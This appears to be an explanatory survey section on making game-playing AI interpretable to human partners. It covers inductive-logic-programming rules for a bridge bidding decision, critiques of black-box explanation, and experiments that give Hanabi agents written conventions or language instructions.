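
### Bidding or passing after a double

Ventos and colleagues studied one decision, whether South should pass or bid after West opens 4♠, North doubles, and East passes. West's opening shows at least seven spades and at most ten points. Taken literally, North's double only raises the stakes, but by convention it also shows at least 13 points and, unless the hand is very strong, three or more cards in each of the other suits.

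If South passes, West plays 4♠ doubled, and North and South score well if they defeat it. If South bids, the pair normally needs at least 11 tricks. The decision can gain or lose many points, and bridge experts have not agreed on a precise rule for it.

To simulate the decision, the researchers needed to know which hands West and North might hold. Bridge experts wrote 17 rules for West's opening. Many depend on vulnerability, a scoring condition that makes a side's bonuses and penalties larger. One rule, which applies when only North and South are vulnerable, requires a single heart, exactly two of the four highest spades, and suit lengths of seven, three, two and one.

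Another three rules covered North's double. All of them exclude hands with more than five cards in any suit other than spades, or with five cards in two of those suits. The hand must also have one of the following:

- at least 13 points and at most one spade
- at least 16 points, exactly two spades, and three or more cards in every other suit
- at least 20 points

The experts looked at random deals that met the rules or narrowly failed to, and adjusted the rules until they were satisfied with them. There were no rules for East's pass. In a final run of 70 million random deals, only 10,007, about one in 7,000, fitted both West's and North's rules.

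### Labelling 1,000 hands by simulation

The researchers took 1,000 deals that fitted the rules. For each, they kept South's hand and redealt the other 39 cards until they had 999 more deals that also fitted. This gave them 1,000 South hands with 1,000 deals each. A double-dummy solver calculated the score on every deal for defending 4♠ doubled and for each contract that South's side might reach.

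For a given South hand, let d be the average score for defending. Let b be the average score of the single contract that does best over the 1,000 deals, and let u be the average when South's side reaches the best contract on each deal separately. No single contract can beat the best choice on every deal, so b ≤ u. The researchers labelled the hand as follows:

1. If d > u, the label is "pass", because even a South who always guessed the right contract would do better to defend.
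2. Otherwise, if b > d, the label is "bid".
3. If b is at least 30 points below d, the label is "pass".
4. If none of these holds, the hand has no label.

The last step removed 39 hands and left 961, with 338 labeled "bid" and 623 labeled "pass". A player who always passed would therefore agree with the simulation 65% of the time. The 39 removed hands were close decisions, so including them might slightly lower the reported fidelity, but mistakes on them would matter little.

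### How inductive logic programming works

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces logical rules. It requires positive examples (here, hands labeled "bid"), negative examples (hands labeled "pass"), and background knowledge, which defines the terms that the rules may use, such as a hand's points or the number of cards in a suit. The aim is to find rules that, together with this background knowledge, imply all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In practice, a learner may accept some errors to keep the rules general.

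The rules can contain variables. For example, a rule might be that South bids if the hand has at least six cards in any one suit. This rule covers long hearts, diamonds and clubs, whereas a method with a separate input for each suit would have to learn the three cases separately.

Ventos and colleagues used two existing programs. Aleph builds a list of rules:

1. It picks a "bid" hand that no rule covers yet.
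2. It searches for a combination of conditions that is true of this hand and of many other "bid" hands, but of few "pass" hands.
3. It adds this combination as a rule, sets aside the hands that the rule covers, and starts again.

If the first hand has seven hearts and eight points, the rule "seven hearts and exactly eight points" would cover very few other hands, while "at least six cards in some suit" would cover many. The list of rules can depend on which hand Aleph picks first. A slower setting avoids this by finding the best rule for every "bid" hand and then choosing among those rules.

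The other program, Tilde, builds a decision tree. Each node tests the hand for some property, and the result leads to another test or to a decision.

### Fidelity and size

The researchers repeated the experiment 50 times. Each time, they set aside 140 random hands for testing and trained on up to 810 of the others. They tried three vocabularies. The full vocabulary included the exact high cards in each suit and the hand's exact shape. The reduced vocabulary left out these two terms, and the third contained only the terms that bridge experts used when they later rewrote one of the trees.

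The table shows average fidelity on the test hands after learning from 810 examples. A random forest, in which 100 decision trees vote, serves as a comparison.

| Vocabulary | Learner | Size | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Tilde | 49 nodes | 83.7% |
| Reduced | Tilde | 22 nodes | 89.8% |
| Reduced | Aleph | 16 rules | 85.6% |
| Reduced | Aleph, slower setting | 47 rules | 84.4% |
| Experts' | Tilde | 16 nodes | 87.3% |
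| Experts' | Aleph | 6 rules | 83.5% |
| Experts' | Aleph, slower setting | 20 rules | 88.2% |
| Separate inputs | Random forest | 242 nodes per tree | 86.8% |

When the rules use the experts' vocabulary, larger rule sets match the simulation more closely but are harder to read. A set of six rules differs from the simulation on about 23 of the 140 test hands, and a set of 20 differs on about 17. A player would have to learn 14 more rules to match the simulation on six or seven more hands.

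But a larger description can be less faithful. With the full vocabulary, Tilde produced a tree with very specific tests on high cards and shape, which fitted the training hands but not new ones. Removing the terms for these tests from the vocabulary more than halved the tree and raised its fidelity by six points. The random forest was by far the largest model, yet it matched the simulation less often than the 22-node tree.

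Nodes and rules are different units, so the table's counts don't show whether 22 nodes are easier to read than 20 rules. The experts generally found Tilde's trees harder to read than Aleph's rules.

### The experts' five rules

The experts then took a tree with 15 nodes and rewrote it by hand. They translated it into ordinary bridge terms, merged overlapping ranges, and removed branches that rested on very few hands. Under the resulting rules, South bids with any of the following and otherwise passes:

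1. No spades.
2. Six or more cards in a suit other than spades, or at least 16 points.
3. One spade, 6–15 points, and a 5-4-3-1 or 5-5-2-1 shape.
4. Two spades, 7–15 points, and a 5-5-2-1 shape.
5. Two spades, 11–15 points, and a 5-4-2-2 shape.

Suppose South holds ♠7 ♥KJ984 ♦K1063 ♣Q52. The hand has nine points, one spade and a 5-4-3-1 shape, so South bids under rule 3. If the ♣2 were the ♠5, the shape would be 5-4-2-2 with two spades. Rule 5 requires 11 points for that shape, so South would pass.

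The rules agree with the simulation on 90.6% of all 961 hands and disagree on about 90. The percentage is not directly comparable with those in the table, because some of the 961 hands were used to build the tree. The hand counts at the ends of the tree's branches add up to 310, so the other 651 hands were not used to build it. Even if all the disagreements were among those 651, the rules would match the simulation on 86% of them.

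The experts' tidying also changed some decisions. If the ♦K in the first hand were the ♦2, South would have six points and still bid under rule 3. In the original tree, South passes with exactly six points, but only three hands supported that branch, so the experts dropped it. The five rules also leave out vulnerability, although it was one of the most important inputs to the random forest.

Using the experts' vocabulary, Aleph learned a set of 15 rules that agreed with the simulation on 89.7% of the 961 hands. The experts later translated these rules, and the result was very similar to their own rules except near the boundaries. With a six-card suit, for example, the experts' rule 2 always has South bid, while Aleph's version generally requires at least five points with one spade, seven with two and ten with three. The experts thought that studying these boundaries more closely could add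 to what bridge players know.

North can also use the rules in reverse, as GIB does with its database. If South follows them and passes, South must have at least one spade, at most 15 points, and no six-card suit outside spades. Programs can make similar inferences during the card play. In *Reducing incompleteness in the game of Bridge using PLP*, Li, Thépaut and Ventos (2020) gave a program five written rules for choosing the first card of the play. The program used these rules to estimate the hand of the player who played that card.

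### Applying the method to a self-play bidder

The black box in this experiment was a simulation, not a network that had learned by self-play. The experts had supplied the meanings of West's and North's calls, so there was no unfamiliar convention to discover. Ventos and colleagues showed that readable rules can approximate a complicated calculation about one bridge decision, but not that they can describe a bidding system no person designed.

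The same learning programs could work with a self-play bidder. Researchers could take the deals and calls from the network, so they would not need expert rules for the other hands.

Choosing the vocabulary would be harder. Points and suit lengths worked for the decision over 4♠, but a network's bids might depend on combinations of cards that players have no name for. Low fidelity might then mean only that the vocabulary lacked the right term. An odd meaning is not necessarily hard to express. The 2♥ reply in two-suit mini-bridge, which showed two or four hearts but not three, would take only two rules.

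The work also covered just one position in one auction, and the rules determine only whether South should bid, not what to bid. A human partner would need descriptions of many other calls. Ventos and colleagues did not test whether anyone played better, alone or with a partner, after learning the rules.

### NooK's match without bidding

NukkAI's best-known result does not fill these gaps. In March 2022, its program NooK outscored eight world champions in Paris at playing the cards as declarer. Brogan's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* reports that the champions played 800 deals, in 80 sets of ten, against two robot defenders, and that NooK then faced the same robots. *Bridge to Explainable AI* reports that the organisers had fixed the contracts in advance and that NooK had the better score in 67 of the 80 sets.

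NooK and the champions never played against each other, and nobody bid. *Artificial intelligence keeps beating humans at games* (Vanian, 2022) quotes criticism from Noam Brown, then a researcher at Meta, who called bidding the hardest part of the game and added that adaptable people are much harder to play with than a fixed robot. The match also did not test communication between partners, because the declarer plays both hands.

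Brogan describes NooK as a "white box" whose workings people can understand. But *Bridge to Explainable AI* reported that NukkAI had not revealed how the program worked, and guessed from the company's earlier papers that neural networks chose the first few cards. The match is therefore good evidence of NooK's skill against those robots, but not of how well its decisions could be explained.

Brogan also reported that NukkAI would turn to bidding next, but the company appears to have published no further work on it. *Comment gagner*, a 2023 paper by Kazi Aoual, Rouveirol and colleagues, is about explaining winning play in a much simplified form of bridge. On its page *NukkAI*, Aleph, one of the company's investors (not the learning program of the same name), now describes NukkAI's work as decision-making systems for aviation, defence and logistics.

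### Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that researchers should not build separate explanations for black boxes that make important decisions, because such an explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, people could use it instead. An explanation with 90% fidelity is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot trust either the explanation or the black box.

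This applies to the five bridge rules, which have about that fidelity. The problem gets worse when a player has to interpret several calls. If descriptions of three calls were each right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

However, fidelity doesn't measure how many points each wrong decision loses, which may be ten or several hundred. The simulation had already produced average scores for passing and bidding with each hand, so the researchers could have calculated how many points a player would lose by following the rules, but they did not report that figure.

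Rudin also points out that an explanation can predict a program's decisions without describing how the program makes them. Suppose a program uses age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. If both are correlated with race, a rule based on race could match many of the program's predictions, even though the program doesn't use race. Rudin would call this rule a summary of predictions rather than an explanation.

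The distinction matters less in bridge, where a partner only needs to know what a bid shows. If having no spades reliably predicts a bid, North can use that fact even if the program never counts spades. A summary could still fail in auctions unlike those it came from, because features that usually occur together may not do so there.

Rudin's alternative is to build readable models from the start. She denies that readable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and five co-authors restate her proposal that anyone who wants to use a black box for a high-stakes decision should first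 have to prove that no readable model is about as accurate. Ventos and colleagues cite this paper as a reason not to explain their random forest, although they describe their method as a way to explain black boxes.

A bridge program could follow Rudin's advice by using the five rules to make its decisions. The rules would then describe its decisions exactly, and the only drawback would be losing points on hands where the simulation does better. No one has shown that this would work for a whole bidding system. The strongest learned bidders beat WBridge5, which uses hand-written rules, although perhaps partly by confusing it. A misunderstood bid only loses points in a game, so a human partner might reasonably prefer an imperfect description to none.

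### When learned rules help people

Rules that accurately describe a program's play may still be of no use to a person who has to learn them. In 1988, the machine learning pioneer Donald Michie distinguished three levels of achievement for a learning program. A weak learner improves as it gets more data, and a strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches people, so that they perform better than if they had studied only the data. The five bridge rules show that NukkAI's method reaches the second level, but no one has tested whether it reaches the third. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) still recommends this kind of test, which checks whether people can use an explanation correctly.

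Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measured the effect of an explanation as

average accuracy after studying the explanation − average accuracy after studying examples alone.

Experiments with the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses, showed both positive and negative effects. Players take turns claiming nine territories and win by holding all three on one island or three with the same resource. A program using inductive logic programming learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The two-move rule is to create two threats at once while the opponent has none, because the opponent can block only one.

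The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, whose initial scores were neither very high nor very low. All of them answered 15 test questions, practised on nine positions with the correct answers, and then took a similar test. Half of them also saw explanations that the researchers had produced from the learned rules. The results depended on the length of the win:

| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanations |
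|---|---|
| One | No clear effect |
| Two | Better than practice alone (p = 0.028) |
| Three | Performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". A rule must be simple enough to learn and take less effort to apply than solving the problem without it. The one-move rule saves no effort, because a player can see the winning move anyway. The full three-move rule has seven parts, but participants could rarely describe more than two to four parts of a strategy. They may have learned a fragment of the rule and applied it wrongly. The researchers estimated the limit partly from the same participants' answers, so the experiment does not test it independently. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect.

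Teaching rules in a suitable order can make complicated ones easier to learn. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without programming experience to merge two sorted lists and to sort a jumbled one. People understood more when they learned merging, the simpler task, first. A bidding system might likewise be easier to learn if each new rule built on earlier ones.

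*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that tested whether language models could write the explanations. In it, 144 people learned to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Forty practised without explanations, 62 read explanations that language models had written from learned rules, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related tasks.

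Among the 56 people who did well on their first question, those with the experts' explanations scored higher on circuits than either of the other groups. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence. Language models acting as judges, however, had rated the longer, machine-written kind of explanation above the simple templates that helped people in earlier studies. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might write better explanations, but a good rating from another model would not show that people learn more from them.

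Each of the five bridge rules probably falls within the cognitive window, because a player only has to count points and suit lengths instead of imagining 1,000 deals. A complete system might contain hundreds of such rules, and remembering them all could be harder than applying any one. Researchers could test whether the rules fall within the window by giving two groups of players the same hands and correct calls, but giving only one group the rules. Both groups would then bid new hands and infer a partner's hand from its bids. No one appears to have run such an experiment with a learned bridge program.

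## Giving learning agents written conventions in advance

Researchers can also write down the conventions first and then train the agent to use them. A human partner can then read the same description before the first game. Hanabi suits this approach because its players have already written detailed guides.

### The H-Group guide

Members of H-Group agree on their conventions before a game, and they began documenting them officially as the list grew. H-Group's beginner's guide teaches a few basic ideas:

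- The "chop" is a player's oldest card that no hint has touched. It is the card the player will normally discard next.
- A hint either promises that a card can be played or protects a card from being discarded.
- Each hint is about only one card, called its focus, even if it touches several.
- Under the Good Touch Principle, players give hints only about cards that the team will eventually play.

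H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* adds a rule for finding the focus. If the hint touches the chop, the chop is the focus. Otherwise, the focus is the newest card receiving its first hint. A hint can protect a card only if that card is on the chop, and only in certain cases, such as when a rank hint touches a 5.

Suppose the red stack has reached 1, Bob has had no hints about the cards in his hand, and Ann tells him which of them are red. The table omits advanced signals such as the finesse.

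| Bob's cards, newest first | Literal content | Meaning under H-Group's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Green 4 | Not red | Nothing more |
| Red 2 | Red | The red 2, so play it |
| Blue 1 | Not red | Nothing more |
| Red 4 | Red | Red 3, 4 or 5, so keep it |
| Yellow 3 (chop) | Not red | Discard this next |

The hint doesn't touch the chop, so its focus is the newer red card, which means that card can be played. The only playable red card is the 2. The other red card must also be useful, so it can't be another 1 or 2. If Bob sees no other red cards, nine red cards are unaccounted for, and only two of them are 2s. If he knew only that the card was red, playing it would fail 7/9 of the time, or 78%.

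If the red 4 and the yellow 3 swapped places, the same hint would touch the chop. Its focus would then be the red 4, and Bob might play that card and lose a life. Ann should instead tell him which card is a 2, since that hint touches only the card she wants him to play.

The guide is incomplete and subject to change. H-Group's *Intro & Warning* says that the group sometimes changes conventions or adds new ones, and it tells new players to skip the longer strategy reference. Chen quotes a passage from the strategy document saying that conventions are not laws that players must always follow. An agent that followed the written rules exactly could therefore still surprise an experienced member.

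### Other groups have different rules

On Board Game Arena, another website where people play Hanabi, the person who creates a table chooses the conventions and can display them to the other players. In the site's forum thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, one player recommends H-Group's guide but warns that its rule about the chop doesn't apply to colour hints on Board Game Arena. In the swapped position, a player there might therefore still take Ann's red hint to be about the red 2.

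The rules can differ even on which card to discard. *Contextual Conventions for 2P No Variant Hanabi*, a guide for two players, protects the four oldest cards of the starting hand. A player following this guide with no hints would therefore discard the newest card first, while an H-Group player would discard the oldest.

Researchers can also use a familiar convention's name for a different convention. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that guides one agent in a two-player team towards a chosen convention. One of its two examples in Hanabi is "The Chop", which it defines as discarding the newest card that has not been hinted. H-Group players discard the oldest such card, so an agent trained on that definition would discard from the wrong end of its hand when playing with them.

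### Turning conventions into actions

Bredell, Engelbrecht and Schoeman (2024), in *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi*, add human-style conventions to the list of actions from which an agent chooses. Each convention has four parts:

1. An initial condition determines when a player can start it.
2. Continuation conditions determine when other players can join in.
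3. A termination condition determines when it ends.
4. A written policy turns each stage into a legal move, based on what the acting player can see.

When one agent starts a convention, a new action that continues it becomes available to the others. They can choose this action, ignore it, or start another convention if they know something that makes that a better choice. The method adds no communication channel, since the partner still sees only an ordinary hint, discard or play.

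In the position above, Ann's network might choose "start a play hint", which the written policy would turn into naming red. Bob's network could then choose "continue the play hint", which would make him play the newer red card. The networks only have to learn when starting or continuing the convention is worthwhile, and don't have to discover what the hint means by trial and error.

Bredell and colleagues tested the method with Rainbow, the general learning method that Bard and colleagues had used. Conventions made training considerably faster. They also raised final scores in games with three to five players, but not with two. The trained agents chose conventions about 70% of the time.

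They also aimed to reduce the amount of training. They report that SAD, the method Other-Play was built on, needs billions of samples, at least 40 processor cores, two high-end graphics cards and 72 hours.

The conventions also improved cross-play. Agents from separate runs all learned from the same list, so a convention's meaning did not depend on the random numbers used in training. This advantage depends on sharing the list, so a Board Game Arena player might misread an agent that had learned H-Group's rules. Bredell and colleagues tested programs with each other but not with people.

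### Turning an instruction into a preference

A programmer has to write conditions and a policy for every convention in that method. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, instead used a language model to turn an ordinary sentence into a preference for some actions over others. During training, their agent chooses the action a that maximises

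Q(h, a) + λ log p(a),

where h is what the player has seen so far, and Q(h, a) is the network's current estimate of the score that will follow. The prior, p(a), is a set of probabilities based on the instruction, and λ sets its weight.

In Hanabi, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether the player should take each kind of action after each possible move by the partner. They set g(a) to 1 if the model considered "yes" more likely than "no", and to 0 otherwise. The prior was then

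p(a) = exp(β g(a)) / (sum of exp(β g(b)) over all legal actions b),

where β is a constant. The denominator is the same for every action. Taking the logarithm therefore shows that an approved action simply gets a bonus of λβ over one that the model rejects.

Suppose this bonus is 0.5. If the network estimates 18.0 points for an approved action and 18.3 for a rejected one, the agent chooses the approved action. If the estimate for the rejected action is 19.0, the agent chooses that one instead. The agent can therefore use the instruction to choose between conventions that work about equally well, without being forced into mistakes that lose many points. The researchers also reduced λ during training.

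The experiments used two instructions. The colour instruction told the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner had named, and otherwise to consider giving a colour hint. The rank instruction was the same with the words "color" and "rank" swapped. The language model's input included only the partner's last move, not the cards or the rules of the game. Its output could guide the agent to respond to colour hints by playing, but could not indicate which colour to name or when a hint would be useful. The agent learned this through reinforcement learning, starting from a first-level off-belief agent.

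The researchers trained three agents with each version of Q-learning:

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play between runs |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 23.96 | 23.77 |
| Colour instruction | 23.78 | 23.77 |
| Rank instruction | 23.92 | 23.78 |

The instructions lowered self-play scores by at most 0.2 points and made no difference to cross-play scores, but they did change how the agents played. The agent without an instruction used both colour and rank hints to point out playable cards, while each of the others relied heavily on the kind named in its instruction.

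Adding the prior after an agent had finished training worked less well. It lowered the agent's self-play score and hardly improved its play with an agent trained on the same instruction. The instruction apparently has to influence the agent while it is still forming its conventions.

### Ten people read the instruction

Hu and Sadigh then asked ten people to play one game with each of three agents, in random order. One agent had been trained without an instruction. The other two were the colour agent and the rank agent. Each person saw the instruction for only one of these two, either colour or rank, and read it before playing with that agent. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

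| Partner | Mean score | Games lost | Mean in the other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without an instruction | 9.80 ± 3.35 | 5 of 10 | 19.6 |
| Trained with an instruction that the person did not see | 7.80 ± 3.23 | 6 of 10 | 19.5 |
| Trained with an instruction that the person read | 18.70 ± 2.18 | 1 of 10 | 20.8 |

The last column follows from the others. In the bottom row, for example, 187 points over nine games gives an average of 20.8. The main benefit of reading the instruction was that teams lost far fewer games. Reading it made little difference to the score in games they did not lose.

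The agents in the bottom two rows had the same kinds of training, so comparing them isolates the effect of what the person knew. The difference is 10.9 points, or about 2.8 standard errors if we treat the games as independent. Ten games per condition are too few to measure the effect precisely, but a benefit this large is unlikely to be due to chance. People who had not read the simple instruction did no better with the agent trained on it than with the ordinary agent, so that training was not enough by itself.

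People who had read the instruction also found the agents easier to understand, more predictable and more trustworthy. On average, they rated the statement that the agent followed its instruction 6.0 out of 7, and the statement that the instruction helped them 6.2.

In the experiment, nobody gave people a short description of the ordinary agent's conventions, so we don't know whether training an agent on an instruction works better than describing an agent's conventions after training. The ordinary agent mixed colour and rank hints, so its description would probably have been longer.

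### Language models that already know some conventions

A current language model can read a convention guide without separate training. The main published test remains AH2AC2, where DeepSeek-R1 scored higher in two-player games when it had a description of H-Group's conventions. That model dates from 2025, and no comparable score for a late-2026 model appears to have been published. No one appears to have tested a language model as a person's bridge partner using a written system.

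Language models may also use a convention that the players have not agreed on. Hayler and colleagues gave two models a reduced version of Hanabi without telling them to use particular conventions. Many of their failures came from the Good Touch Principle, under which hints should touch only cards that will eventually be played. The player receiving a hint relied on the principle, but the player giving the hint had not followed it. The models had presumably learned the principle from text about Hanabi.

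The researchers also asked language models to write complete strategies as computer code. Unlike a neural network, such a strategy is readable, because its code defines what each signal means. But strategies written separately often failed when paired. In the cat-and-dog game, some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so they matched "cat" with "on". Others treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1, and matched "cat" with "off". A person could learn either rule immediately, but players using different rules would always misunderstand each other.

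A model's explanation of its signal may not describe a stable habit either. When Hayler and colleagues renamed the signals "red light" and "blue light", or translated the game into German, several models changed how they played. The payoffs were the same, so an explanation based on the signal's natural meaning could not have applied to every version.

The researchers then gave both players a short written principle instead of a particular convention. The principle was to avoid any signalling convention that they could replace with an equivalent one. With this principle, agents in the cat-and-dog game consistently removed the wall and earned the safe 5 points. The principle reduced failures in six of nine small games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

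But the principle also prevented useful conventions. When players had time to establish a convention during play, they kept choosing the safe option. A shorter principle, developed by another language model through repeated trials, worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast. This principle was to prefer actions that would make sense under several interpretations. Neither principle would help much in full Hanabi if it stopped players from agreeing on anything beyond the literal content of hints.

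### Whether written conventions cost points

An agent that has to use human conventions may miss better ones. Bredell and colleagues' two-player agents averaged 20.65 points in self-play, while the best score listed in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) was 24.62. Most of this four-point gap probably comes from the agents' learning method, Rainbow, rather than the conventions, because Rainbow had already averaged 20.64 without written conventions in Bard and colleagues' tests.

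Hu and Sadigh's results are better evidence because their agents differed only in the instruction. The loss was at most 0.2 points. Their instructions were much less restrictive than H-Group's guide. Nobody appears to have measured how much a strong agent's score drops when it has to follow a complete human system.

The loss in score may be larger with more players, where codes like HatBot's are especially effective. According to Bredell and colleagues, the best hand-written program averages 24.89 points in five-player games. SAD, which invented its own conventions, reached only 22.06. Human conventions may therefore be weaker than the best possible code but no weaker than those an agent would find by itself.

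Written conventions can give an agent a signal that it would not have found on its own. Off-belief agents never learned to use a hint about one card to get another played. Bredell and colleagues took their conventions from H-Group's principles, including the finesse, which is a hint of this kind, so their agents could choose it from the start.

However, not every sensible convention helps. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) describes a search program that used a convention for pointing out playable cards. The researchers also tried a similar convention for cards the partner could discard, but it did not improve the program's performance.

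### Meanings that nobody wrote down

Written conventions leave some choices open, and agents can develop their own meanings for those choices during self-play. Hu and Sadigh first tested their method on a game with five numbered balls, some worth 1 point and the rest worth −1. Alice sees the values and names a number, and Bob either takes a ball or quits. Any ball he takes goes back with a value of −1. Bob's instruction was to choose the number Alice named, but it did not specify when to quit.

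In all ten training runs, Alice learned to repeat her last number when no good balls remained, and Bob learned to quit when she did. This unwritten rule is easy to guess because a ball Bob has just taken can't be worth taking again. Ordinary self-play also found perfect strategies, but its runs settled on different and much less obvious rules.

The Hanabi agents also had a habit of their own. They mostly gave hints about the newest card and then played it, although neither instruction mentioned a card's position. If a hint touched three cards, a person who followed the instruction literally would not know which one to play first. The agent trained without an instruction had the same habit, so the habit may have come from the off-belief agent that all the training started from.

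The language model could also have introduced arbitrary preferences. In one case, the partner had pointed out the cards in positions A and C, and GPT-3.5 gave a higher probability to playing B than to playing a card further along, though nothing in the instruction justified the difference. Hu and Sadigh used only yes-or-no answers partly to keep such biases out of training.

Agents can add extra meanings to a detailed guide too. In the first position above, Ann could get Bob to play the red 2 by naming either red or the rank 2. Two agents trained together could use this choice to send another message, perhaps about which card to discard next. A person who knew the guide would still play the right card but would miss the other message. If the agent then acted as though its partner had understood, the team could lose points.

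Forbidding such meanings one at a time may not work. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) reports blocking experiments in which off-belief agents often used the same information in a different situation when they could not use it in the usual one. Bredell and colleagues' agents also had ordinary actions available alongside the conventions, and the list did not fix what those actions would come to mean.

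Researchers could look for unwritten meanings by changing the calculation in *The Convention Gap* to assume that both players follow the written conventions. If an agent's plays still failed less often than predicted, its partner's hints would probably be conveying something the guide left out. No one appears to have made this calculation for an agent trained on written conventions.
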